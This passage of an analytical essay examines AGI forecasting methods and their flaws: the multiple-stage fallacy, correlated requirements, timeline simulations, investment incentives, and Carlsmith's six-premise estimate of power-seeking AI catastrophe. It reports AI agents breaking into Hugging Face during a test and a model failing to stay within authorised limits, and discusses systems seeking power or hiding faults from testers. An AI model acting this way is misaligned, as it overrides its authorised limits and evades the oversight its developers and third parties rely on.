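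They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The ten steps would need a geometric mean of about 79% to reach 10%, and theirs is about 58%. Raising every step by ten percentage points, capped at 100%, gives 2.3%, nearly six times the original answer. They also used the same ten steps to estimate a 41% chance by 2100, so the method doesn't always produce tiny numbers.

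### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should forecast this way. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example in the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%.

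jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply on a personal blog, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis of what goes wrong:

- Forecasters use the probability of a later stage in the world as they know it, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has succeeded. Even those who try to do this usually don't adjust far enough.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't necessary.
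- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. A sceptic can then lower the answer by listing more stages.

Dividing a requirement into smaller ones can lower the combined estimate. Suppose a requirement has an 80% chance of being met, and somebody divides it into four. To be consistent, the four should have conditional probabilities of about 95% each. A forecaster who finds 95% overconfident and gives each one 80% ends up with a combined probability of 41%.

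The multiplication itself is valid, because the probability that several things all happen always equals the product of their conditional probabilities. Any error must be in the list or in the numbers. Silver's case is also a single forecast, and the wiki entry concedes that he may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, since unlikely things do happen. His mistake was more probably the implied 25% for the final two stages.

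jefftk defends the method partly on the ground that businesses use it successfully all the time. A company estimates what share of visitors will look at a product, what share of those will start to buy it and what share will finish, then multiplies. This works, but the company can measure each share on thousands of visitors. Nobody has a record of how often civilisations that invent AGI algorithms go on to build cheap robots. His other argument is better. Listing the steps forces a forecaster to think about each one, which counteracts the usual tendency to underestimate how long a project will take.

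jefftk's own experience supports both sides. Yudkowsky had criticised jefftk's staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. jefftk wanted it to work, and he had estimated the chance of each failure assuming the earlier ones didn't happen. But in his first version, the chances he assigned to "other" failures at the various stages added up to 75%, which he later decided was too much. So even a careful forecaster who doesn't want a low answer can produce one by adding categories.

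### Steps that aren't strictly necessary

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of the fallacy and defended themselves against it in the essay. They say they chose generic steps that don't assume any particular algorithm or design. They firmly commit to only one technical assumption, that AGI in 2043 would run on transistors from expensive factories. The generic steps are a good answer to anyone who thinks they forgot brain emulation, because any of the seven MTAIR routes could satisfy their first row.

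It doesn't address another complaint, that several of their requirements trade off against each other. One critic compared their method to calculating the chance that five random quantities will add up to more than their average total, and getting 1 in 32 by requiring each to exceed its own average. If the five follow bell curves, the correct answer is 1 in 2, since a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, better algorithms need fewer chips, and more skilful AI can manage with clumsier robots.

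Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which allow for such connections. The critic was right to answer that conditioning doesn't help. It gives the correct chance that all five quantities are above average, but they didn't all need to be. However, the criticism applies only to the rows for algorithms, learning and robots. The 16% for running costs allows for cheap hardware making up for demanding software, and the 46% for production averages over a wide range of possible needs.

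When the same critic asked what the 60% for algorithms covers, Sanders explained that it is the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. But the next two rows reduce the probability again for time and for compute. The difficulty of self-driving also seems to be counted more than once, as evidence of poor algorithms and of slow learning. In the worst case, the third row already includes everything in the first two. Removing those two would raise the total from 0.4% to 1.7%, and the build requirements alone from 1.1% to 4.4%.

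Another commenter noticed that the list includes surprises that slow AGI down but none that speed it up. He suggested three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss that deadline, the total probability rises to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it is about 3%. Sanders called it "very reasonable" to include such scenarios and agreed that they lead to much higher numbers.

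The commenter is right about the omission, but 14% is too high for someone who accepts the rest of the table. In most of the table's failure scenarios, AGI costs far too much to run, often by several orders of magnitude, and an investment boom alone wouldn't close that gap. The commenter's formula also ignores the risk of war and regulation in the scenarios where a boom makes AGI affordable. Applying the same 38% chance of avoiding such disruptions to those scenarios lowers his two totals to roughly 6% and 1.5%.

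Other commenters accepted most of the numbers but objected that the essay's definition of AGI was too strict, since an expensive AGI might still be dangerous. Removing the rows for running cost and robots raises the product to about 4%, and also removing the row for chips and power raises it to 9%. Sanders replied that the essay used the contest's definition and would have given higher probabilities for a looser one. That justifies the essay as a contest entry, but the organisers had also said that their real interest was the threat to humanity.

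### Whether the probabilities are conditional

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their numbers by pointing out that some differ greatly from those they would give without assuming that the earlier steps had happened. For example, they expect factories and power plants to be built much faster in a world on its way to AGI. They also expect a higher risk of war, because a country whose exports and army were about to become obsolete might attack.

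Their critics found places where they hadn't gone far enough. The war estimate relies heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. But the row above the derailments already assumes a massive increase in chip production, which would probably put many of the new factories elsewhere. Sanders accepted this and said they had perhaps stayed too close to where factories are now. Another commenter doubted that half of severe depressions would delay AGI beyond 2043 and suggested 1 in 10, since past financial crises didn't visibly slow AI research.

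The clearest mistakes the critics found are in the part of the table that affects the total least, so these corrections change little. Cutting the risk of derailment by war from 30% to 10% raises the total from 0.4% to 0.5%, and the change for depressions has even less effect. Removing all five derailment risks raises the total only to 1.1%.

A subtler objection is that there would be almost no time for a derailment after the build requirements are met. If they have only a 1% chance of being met by 2043, then in the worlds where they are, this probably happens just before the deadline. Sanders replied that derailments come before AGI, in a world that would otherwise have reached it on schedule. This reply works, and a late arrival date strengthens it. If AGI is due in 2042, a war that delays it by two years is enough to miss the deadline, while AGI due in 2032 could be delayed by ten years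 and still meet it.

Sanders thought the largest disagreement was about how much AI will speed up its own development. He argued that if AI did half the work of a company with 400 employees, the company would get the work of 800 people. He considered this useful but not path-breaking, because the researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. His critics expected much more acceleration. If they are right, the requirements in the first five rows all become easier to meet at once, which could change the combined probability far more than any correction to the derailments.

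### What correlation does to the total

Two requirements are correlated if meeting one makes meeting the other more likely. Suppose AGI has three requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If either all of them are met or none are, the chance is 50%.

For cases in between, analysts often use a normal copula. Each requirement gets a hidden score from a bell curve, and the requirement holds if its score is above the middle. The analyst then chooses how strongly the scores move together. For three 50% requirements with the same correlation r between each pair,

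P(all three) = 1/8 + 3 × arcsin(r) ÷ 4π.

With r = 0.5, the arcsine is π/6, so the second term is also 1/8 and the total is 25%.

| | All three hold (AND) | At least one holds (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| Always move together | 50% | 50% |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore doubles the result of the AND gate. Multiplying the correct conditional probabilities gives the same answer. The first requirement has a 50% chance of holding, the second has a 67% chance if the first holds, and the third has a 75% chance if the other two hold, which gives a product of 25%. A forecaster who uses 50% for all three has assumed independence, perhaps without noticing.

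The same test shows how much depends on whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conditioned their estimates properly. If their first five percentages were actually unconditional and each pair of requirements had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of meeting all five would be about 8%, not 1.1%. If the requirements were perfectly correlated, it would be 16%, the lowest of the five percentages. They say their figures are conditional, and they clearly did adjust the one for chip production. But they give only the final percentages, so readers can't tell how much they adjusted each one.

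One commenter argued that the first five rows look like aspects of a single trend, in which better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper running and better robots all help each other. This seems plausible for algorithms and running costs, but is less convincing for power stations, which take years to build however good the software is.

For OR gates, by contrast, correlation lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds, as the table shows for three routes. An enthusiast can therefore inflate the probability by listing many routes and treating them as independent. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* presents this error as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Seven independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds, and ten give 65%. If all ten depend on the same unproven idea about intelligence, the true figure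 might be little more than 10%.

### Simulating the requirements together

Analysts can simulate the requirements jointly instead of guessing each conditional probability. They choose distributions for the underlying quantities, such as the compute AGI needs and the rate at which chips improve. A computer draws one value for each quantity, uses these values to calculate when each requirement is met, and applies the gates to those dates to get a single date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the probability is the share of runs in which that single date falls before the deadline.

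Correlations then appear without anyone having to specify them. For example, suppose AGI is equally likely to need a little compute or a lot. If it needs a little, a low price and a sufficient supply of chips each have a 90% chance. If it needs a lot, each has a 10% chance. Each requirement therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But both would hold in about 41% of simulation runs, because the amount of compute AGI needs makes both likely or both unlikely.

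MTAIR's structure suits this method because its routes share some of the same questions. Nearly every route in its diagram depends partly on whether small improvements in intelligence are easy near the human level. The evolutionary and deep-learning routes both become harder if environments that push learners towards general intelligence are rare, which the team calls the hard paths hypothesis. A simulation that draws one answer to each question and uses it for every route it affects will make the routes succeed and fail together to the right extent, provided the analyst has included the right connections.

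The AI Futures Model, released at the end of 2025, is a current example of a detailed simulation. It covers the automation of coding, then of research taste (judging which experiments are worth doing), and then a possible intelligence explosion. Its target for coding is the Automated Coder, which exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a demanding standard for software, but it falls well short of AI that can do nearly all cognitive work.

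Three months after the model's release, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast by a similar amount. A copy of the post on another forum, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), lists a switch to the newer version of METR's measurements of task length as one of the reasons. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but moving a median by more than a year in three months suggests that the model's output depends heavily on one series of measurements.

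METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes that criticism. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them determines whether successive doublings of task length get easier or harder. According to METR, changing this parameter can move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows how much forecast dates can depend on one parameter, the percentage by which each doubling is shorter or longer than the last. If task length doubles every four months, twenty doublings take 80 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take only 35 months. If each takes 10% longer, they take 19 years. Forecasters can hardly tell these cases apart using a few years of noisy data, and a simulation that draws the parameter from a wide distribution will produce dates spread across all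 of them.

METR's alternative model has eight parameters. METR grants that a complicated model can be more accurate, but thinks such models are more sensitive to their assumptions, harder to understand and more likely to fit noise in the data. The model's date of about 2032 for automating 99% of AI research doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's date of 2028 for automating software engineering, which is a lower bar.

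Joint simulation therefore solves the problem of correlation but leaves the choice of inputs to the analyst. It can't include a route that everyone has overlooked, and running it thousands of times doesn't improve a guess about any one parameter. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams challenge the core assumptions of influential models, publish how the results change when the inputs change, and compare the predictions with what happens. With 33 parameters, many different settings can match the same past and still produce forecasts that differ by decades. Of the three recommendations, comparing predictions with new results is the one that would rule out most of these settings.

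## How incentives change what is affordable

Every model of the build condition needs a figure for the developer's budget. Investors put more money into AI when they expect more profit from it, and companies spend more when they fear losing to a rival. MTAIR's budget rule allows for company races and state projects. So the chance that somebody can afford AGI depends partly on how much people want it, which Carlsmith treats as a separate premise.

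Suppose investors are equally likely to be keen on AGI or lukewarm about it. If they are keen, there is an 80% chance that a developer can afford the system by the deadline and, given that, a 90% chance of strong incentives to build it. If they are lukewarm, the chances are 20% and 50%. (All these figures are invented.) The probability that both conditions hold is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 41%.

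An analyst who counts the same incentive twice can get an estimate that is too high or too low. An optimist who assumes keen investors at both steps multiplies 80% by 90% and gets 72%, without considering how likely keen investors are. If a pessimist instead treats the two conditions as independent, the result is 50% times 70%, or 35%, which counts the chance of lukewarm investors twice. Investors were probably keen if the system has become affordable, so the 70% should be 82%.

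The other common error is to treat the budget as fixed. The projections given earlier for the largest training run of 2030 range from $5.7 billion to $525 billion. In the example with a 50% chance for that year, a budget ten times larger raises the chance to 63%.

One way to separate affordability from incentives is to call a system affordable if some company or government could raise the money, supposing it believed the system would work. Whether anyone would want to then falls under the incentive condition. This works well for a single purchase but less well over decades, because cheap chips and efficient algorithms will exist in 2035 only if somebody had a reason to pay for factories and research in 2030.

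### Agents or services

Carlsmith puts the probability of strong incentives at 80%, and he has three reasons for expecting people to want APS systems in particular. The plainest is that they would be useful, since much valuable work, such as running a company or a research programme, involves making plans and understanding how other people will respond to them. He also thinks that agentic systems may be the most efficient to develop. Training one system with a broad understanding of the world and then adapting it to many jobs could be cheaper than building a tool for each job, even if most of the jobs don't need an agent. Finally, planning might emerge as a by-product of training on hard tasks, whether or not the developers wanted it.

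The engineer K. Eric Drexler makes the contrary case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and people would decide what to do with the result. Services could also do the research that improves other services, so he thinks even very fast AI progress doesn't require a general agent with long-term goals. He accepts that people could build such agents, but argues that they could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without them.

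Drexler's argument is strong for tasks that have a clear specification and results somebody can check, but weaker where the hard part is deciding what to do next. Somebody has to coordinate the services, and if a person does that slowly and expensively, automating the work would be profitable. Carlsmith's by-product argument is harder to assess because it depends on what training produces, which can't be inferred from customer demand.

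The disagreement matters for budgets because not all spending on AI goes to APS systems. If Drexler is right, companies could buy enormous numbers of chips to supply services, and those chips could also train an agent. The services would make the agent affordable while leaving less reason to build it, whereas in the example with keen and lukewarm investors, feasibility and incentives move in the same direction.

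### Davidson's loop

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, lets budgets change with what AI can do. He asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. His target is easier to meet than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's because it leaves out physical work and doesn't require anyone to have deployed the system.

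The model repeats a loop at each time step. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Some of the extra output pays for a larger training run, and the better chips and algorithms make each dollar go further. The effective compute of the largest run is the product of the same three factors that Cotra used, but here the spending depends on the economy:

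spending on the largest run = world output × share of output spent on that run.

If automation raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on training also grows four percentage points faster, even if its share of the economy stays the same.

To estimate the effect on output, Davidson uses a range. Automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least

1 ÷ (1 − x),

because people can move to the remaining tasks, and by at most the cube of that, if there are unlimited AI workers for the automated ones. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. The upper limit is finite because the work that only people can do holds everything else back. In the full model, a shortage of machines and equipment holds it back further.

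In Davidson's model, investors change their behaviour at "wake up", when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Spending on hardware research then grows 17% a year instead of about 4%, and human labour in software research grows 25% a year instead of about 20%. Worldwide spending on AI chips doubles roughly every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run grows rapidly until it reaches a cap. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about five doublings of price-performance for hardware, but only 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software.

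His best guess is that full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms and that 20% automation requires 10³². In the model, crossing that gap takes about 12 years with human effort alone and about five with help from AI. When he ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median was about three years. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives with the same distribution of training requirements. In a comparison using his best-guess inputs, help from early AI brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two.

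If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap between it and the requirement for partial automation makes AGI arrive *sooner*, because weaker systems become useful earlier and their revenue starts to fund their successors. A forecaster who thinks AI will be worth little until it can do everything should therefore expect a longer wait.

The main weakness is that Davidson chose the investors' response himself. He acknowledges that he doesn't model the incentives to invest, and he uses the word "hacky" for his assumptions about spending before and after "wake up". In his model, investors get more enthusiastic when AI reaches a threshold, whether or not anyone has made a profit. They don't lose enthusiasm when a product fails or a rival copies it. The model also has no delay between developing AI and deploying it, so investors get their returns too soon.

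### GATE's planner

In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner chooses each year how to divide the world's output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also chooses how to divide the available compute between training and running AI, and makes both choices to get the most value from people's consumption over time.

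The loop has four main steps, here in simplified form:

- Change in hardware stock = new investment × FLOP per dollar − depreciation, which is 30% of the stock each year.
- Effective compute = hardware stock × algorithmic efficiency.
- Labour on an automated task = human workers + compute assigned to the task ÷ compute needed per "digital worker".
- Output = a constant × combined labour⁰·⁶⁵ × ordinary capital⁰·³⁵.

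Output then limits the next round of investment. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective training compute. With the default settings, it stays at 10% until about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP and reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵. At the logarithmic midpoint, 10³³·⁵ FLOP, AI can do 55% of tasks. Extra compute when running the model can substitute for some of the training compute.

Two parameters do a lot to restrain the model. One measures how badly a shortage of one kind of labour holds back the rest, and its default makes tasks complement each other, so a billion digital accountants can't make up for a lack of nurses. The other raises the price of compute when the planner buys in a hurry. If g is the amount added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the ordinary price by

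((1 + 2g)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8g.

Under the formula, adding 10% to the stock costs about a third more than usual, and adding 100% costs ten times the usual price. It is probably too strict for AI chips at present. The world's stock of them tripled in 2025, which by the formula should have made them more than ten times as expensive. It didn't, partly because AI companies could outbid phone and computer makers for factory capacity.

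Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, even with these restraints, the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The planner spends this money long before AI produces much because the potential gain is so large. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of their work. In the default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

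The announcement of the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), also calls the default spending unrealistic and says the results should be treated as qualitative. One reason is that software can replace workers in every task in the model, although much physical work would also need robots. Optional settings make the planner more cautious, for instance by adding a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. If the planner also underestimates the returns to research, the initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still enormous.

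A more basic problem is that the planner collects every benefit of AI, whoever receives it. A real company collects only what its customers pay, and competition may reduce that amount. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub recommends studying how real investment incentives differ from the planner's. He notes that companies might invest too much if the winner of a race can expect a near-monopoly, and that they bear only part of the risk they create. He also doubts that a single fixed number can describe how people and AI work together, since an AI that assists an expert today may supervise that expert later.

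GATE also can't be used to estimate how likely AGI is, because it assumes that enough compute will automate every task. Its true automation curve always reaches 100%, even when the planner doubts that it will. The model can show how the date of AGI changes with spending. One use suggested in the paper is to cap large training runs in the model to see how much regulation would delay automation.

### What companies have spent

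Real spending is a small fraction of what GATE's planner chooses, but it is growing fast. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a paper that puts capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at about $380 billion in 2025 and estimates $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The table compares these figures with the planner's choices, holding world output constant at $110 trillion.

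| | AI or capital spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default, 2025 | $25 trillion | 23% |
| GATE, with doubts and undervalued research | About $16 trillion | 15% |
| Five largest cloud companies, 2025 | $380 billion | 0.3% |
| The same, 2026 (estimate) | $755 billion | 0.7% |
| The same, 2027 (estimate) | $1.09 trillion | 1.0% |

Company totals include some spending unrelated to AI, and analysts calculate them differently. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), gives $410 billion for four companies in 2025, more than the other count gives for five. Both counts show spending rising by at least 75% in a year, much faster than the three-year doubling Davidson expected even after investors recognized AI's economic potential.

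Sales are growing quickly too, but the figures are much less reliable. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on one. All three figures are unaudited annual rates, typically calculated by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in a year.

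If the two newer reports are right, the companies together sell about $135 billion of AI a year. Davidson values 20% of cognitive tasks at roughly $10 trillion a year, so his 6% threshold corresponds to about $3 trillion. Spending has risen sharply while sales are less than a twentieth of that. AI may be able to do far more than customers pay for, in which case it could already have passed the threshold. Or investors may have acted before AI reached the threshold because of what they expect later models to do.

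Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as useful evidence for forecasters because investors make informed bets with their own money at risk. This is reasonable up to a point, but a company that invests because its rivals do isn't adding an independent opinion. Windfall Trust notes that inferring beliefs about productivity from spending requires assumptions about market power, the chance of a boom and the cost of expanding quickly. Forecasters also risk double counting if they take heavy spending as a sign that AGI is near and then enter it in the model as a bigger budget, unless the first step adds information that the second doesn't already contain.

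### When a very large run pays for itself

Leaving out interest and tax, a training run breaks even when

yearly sales = cost of the run ÷ (gross margin × years of sales × chance of success).

Gross margin is the share of each dollar of sales that remains after paying to run the model. Suppose the $180 billion run projected earlier for 2030 has an even chance of producing a system that people will pay for, and that the system would sell for two years at a 50% margin before a better one replaced it. To break even on average, the developer would need a successful system to bring in sales of $360 billion a year, about five times OpenAI's reported rate. That is a lot for one company, but only 0.7% of what workers worldwide are paid.

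| Change to the example | Yearly sales needed |
|---|---|
| None | $360 billion |
| Success is certain | $180 billion |
| Experiments cost as much again as the final run | $720 billion |
| Rivals match the model after six months | $1.44 trillion |
| Without a new model, the company loses its present sales of $70 billion a year | $290 billion, on top of present sales |

Fast copying weakens the incentive more than anything else in the table. If followers can match a new capability a year later with a sixteenth of the compute, as one estimate of catch-up progress implied, a leader may have little time to recover its costs. Investors who expect this will invest less, which makes the build condition harder to meet even though the technology hasn't changed.

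In the last row, rivalry has the opposite effect. At a 50% margin, present sales earn $35 billion a year, or $70 billion over two years, and the run has an even chance of saving them. The run is therefore worth $35 billion to the company even if it attracts no new customers. Most of this money would otherwise go to a competitor, so the economy as a whole gains little. A race can thus lead companies to spend more than the value of the work alone would justify, which is why Golub's worry about overinvestment is relevant to affordability. A government that wanted the system for military reasons might not need to break even.

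### Able to build, and not building

The same loop can run backwards. If sales disappoint, lenders become cautious, chip orders fall, and companies don't build the factories that would have made the next generation of chips cheaper. The effect on feasibility is mixed at first, since a bankrupt company's data centres still exist and somebody may buy them cheaply. After a few years, the missing factories would matter more than the cheap data centres. Regulation that limits what companies can sell has a similar effect, because it reduces expected profits before it stops any particular project.

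Safety problems can also stop a developer that has the money, the chips and the design. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

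OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had built Astra but held back its release, so building a model doesn't always lead to deployment. The halted training runs show that a developer may also choose not to build a model it is able to build.

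None of these pauses counts against the build condition. Their effect on the date depends on how long they last and who joins. In the fast version of the earlier example, a year's halt by every developer would lower the chance of affordable AGI by 2030 from 50% to about 35%, while a halt of a few weeks at one company would hardly change it.

The rivalry that enlarges budgets also makes long pauses less likely. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only with a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month covers internal controls and outside auditors,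 but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that stops alone still bears most of the cost and risks losing its customers to a rival that continues.

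## From the ability to build to the probability of catastrophe

A system that people could afford to build does no harm until they build it, deploy it and lose control of it. Carlsmith gives each of these steps a conditional probability.

### Carlsmith's six premises

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given those above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
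| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

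The third premise is the hardest to judge. Developers select systems for behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives behind it. Carlsmith therefore expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would *never* seek power in unintended ways. But the premise covers only the situations a system encounters after deployment. Training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent such behaviour in those situations, and ordinary testing should catch many faults unless the system hides them.

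On the fourth premise, he expects smaller accidents to give warning first and thinks developers have good reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster. He still thinks such a disaster is more likely than not, because some developers will be much less cautious than others and the careful ones will feel pressure to keep up. He gives the fifth premise a lower probability because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control. He says he hasn't thought very much about the sixth.

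Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His low and high estimates for the premises give an overall probability of about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity.

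He also tried merging the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. This gives 4.6%, slightly less than the six-premise version, so his estimate shows no sign of the multiple-stage fallacy. It's a weak test, though, because he already knew the six-premise result.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. In his note on the change, he doesn't say how much each premise contributed, but the first can't account for all of it. If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070 and nothing else changed, the total would be 7.9%, and adding the extra point or two would still leave it just short of 10%.

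### How far the first premise can move the total

The last five premises multiply to 7.9%, so the whole argument reduces to

probability of catastrophe by 2070 = probability of the first premise × 7.9%.

If progress since 2021 persuades somebody to raise the first premise from 65% to 97%, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.7%. Raising the third premise from 40% to 97% instead would bring the total to 12.5%, because that premise starts lower.

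Changing the probability of the first premise can lower the total by a much larger factor than it can raise it. The total falls to 0.8% if that premise is given a probability of 10%, and to 0.08% if it is given 1%. But someone who is confident that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 still needs the other five premises to estimate the risk.

### Why the other premises may not stay fixed

This calculation assumes that the date of arrival doesn't affect what happens afterwards. It probably does, partly because Carlsmith requires all six premises to come true by 2070. Systems that become feasible in 2060 therefore have ten years in which to go wrong, compared with forty for systems that become feasible in 2030. If the risk were a constant 0.2% a year (an invented figure), the total would be 2.0% over ten years and 7.7% over forty.

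An early arrival also leaves less time for safety research. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) describes the risk as a race in which society must develop safety measures before it develops superintelligence. An analyst would then need a probability distribution for the date of each. Suppose researchers have a 2% chance of completing the necessary safety measures in each year from 2026. The probability that the measures are still missing would be 92% in 2030 and 50% in 2060.

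Researchers learn more, however, from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so work in the last few years before dangerous systems arrive may be more useful than decades of earlier theory. Carlsmith notes that the arrival date also affects how much researchers can learn about future risks from today's systems. If APS systems arrive soon, they will probably be similar to current models, and current safety methods will have a better chance of applying to them.

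The date also affects who can build the systems. If they become feasible while training still costs tens of billions of dollars, only a few companies and governments can build them. A small group can more easily agree on precautions, though its members may be racing each other. If the systems become feasible after costs have fallen, many more developers can build them, and the least cautious may be very careless. This effect makes an early arrival safer, at least until costs fall.

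This table splits the first premise into early and late arrival to show how much these effects could matter. I invented the figures, but chose them so that their averages match Carlsmith's to within about a percentage point.

| | Early (by 2035) | Late (2036 to 2070) |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible in this period | 15% | 50% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 55% | 35% |
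| More than $1 trillion of damage | 75% | 60% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 50% | 35% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| Product of the last five | 15.7% | 5.6% |
| Contribution to the total | 2.35% | 2.79% |

The two contributions add up to 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's total. Suppose the probability of the first premise rises to 97%. If all of the increase goes to late arrival, the total is 6.9%. If the same evidence also makes the expected date earlier, so that early arrival has a probability of 80% and late arrival 17%, the total is 13.5%.

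Early arrival could also be safer than late arrival. If the probabilities of the later premises multiplied to 4% for early arrival and 9% for late arrival, the starting total would again be 5.1%.

| How the 97% divides | Date makes no difference | Early arrival is riskier | Early arrival is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% early, 82% late | 7.7% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| 80% early, 17% late | 7.7% | 13.5% | 4.7% |

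In the bottom right cell, the build condition has become much more likely but the probability of catastrophe has fallen. This seems the less likely case for a 2070 deadline, since early arrival gives the systems more years to cause a disaster and researchers less time to prepare. But the extra years matter only because the forecast stops in 2070. They are irrelevant to whether a catastrophe ever happens, so the case that early arrival is riskier is weaker for someone who cares about that question.

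### What reviewers and superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, collected reviews of his report and published probability estimates from twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, acknowledged that the claims were imprecise but said rough probabilities were preferable to words such as "plausible".

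The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about the same premises. Twenty-one of them, including ten whom the company classed as AI experts, first answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. The last column gives the median final answer.

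| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers, median (range) | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 70% (10% to over 99%) | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% (20% to 90%) | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% (0.1% to 80%) | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% (10% to 95%) | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 50% (under 1% to 95%) | 5% |
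| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% (under 0.1% to 98%) | 40% |
| All six | 5% | About 3% (0.00002% to over 77%) | 1% |

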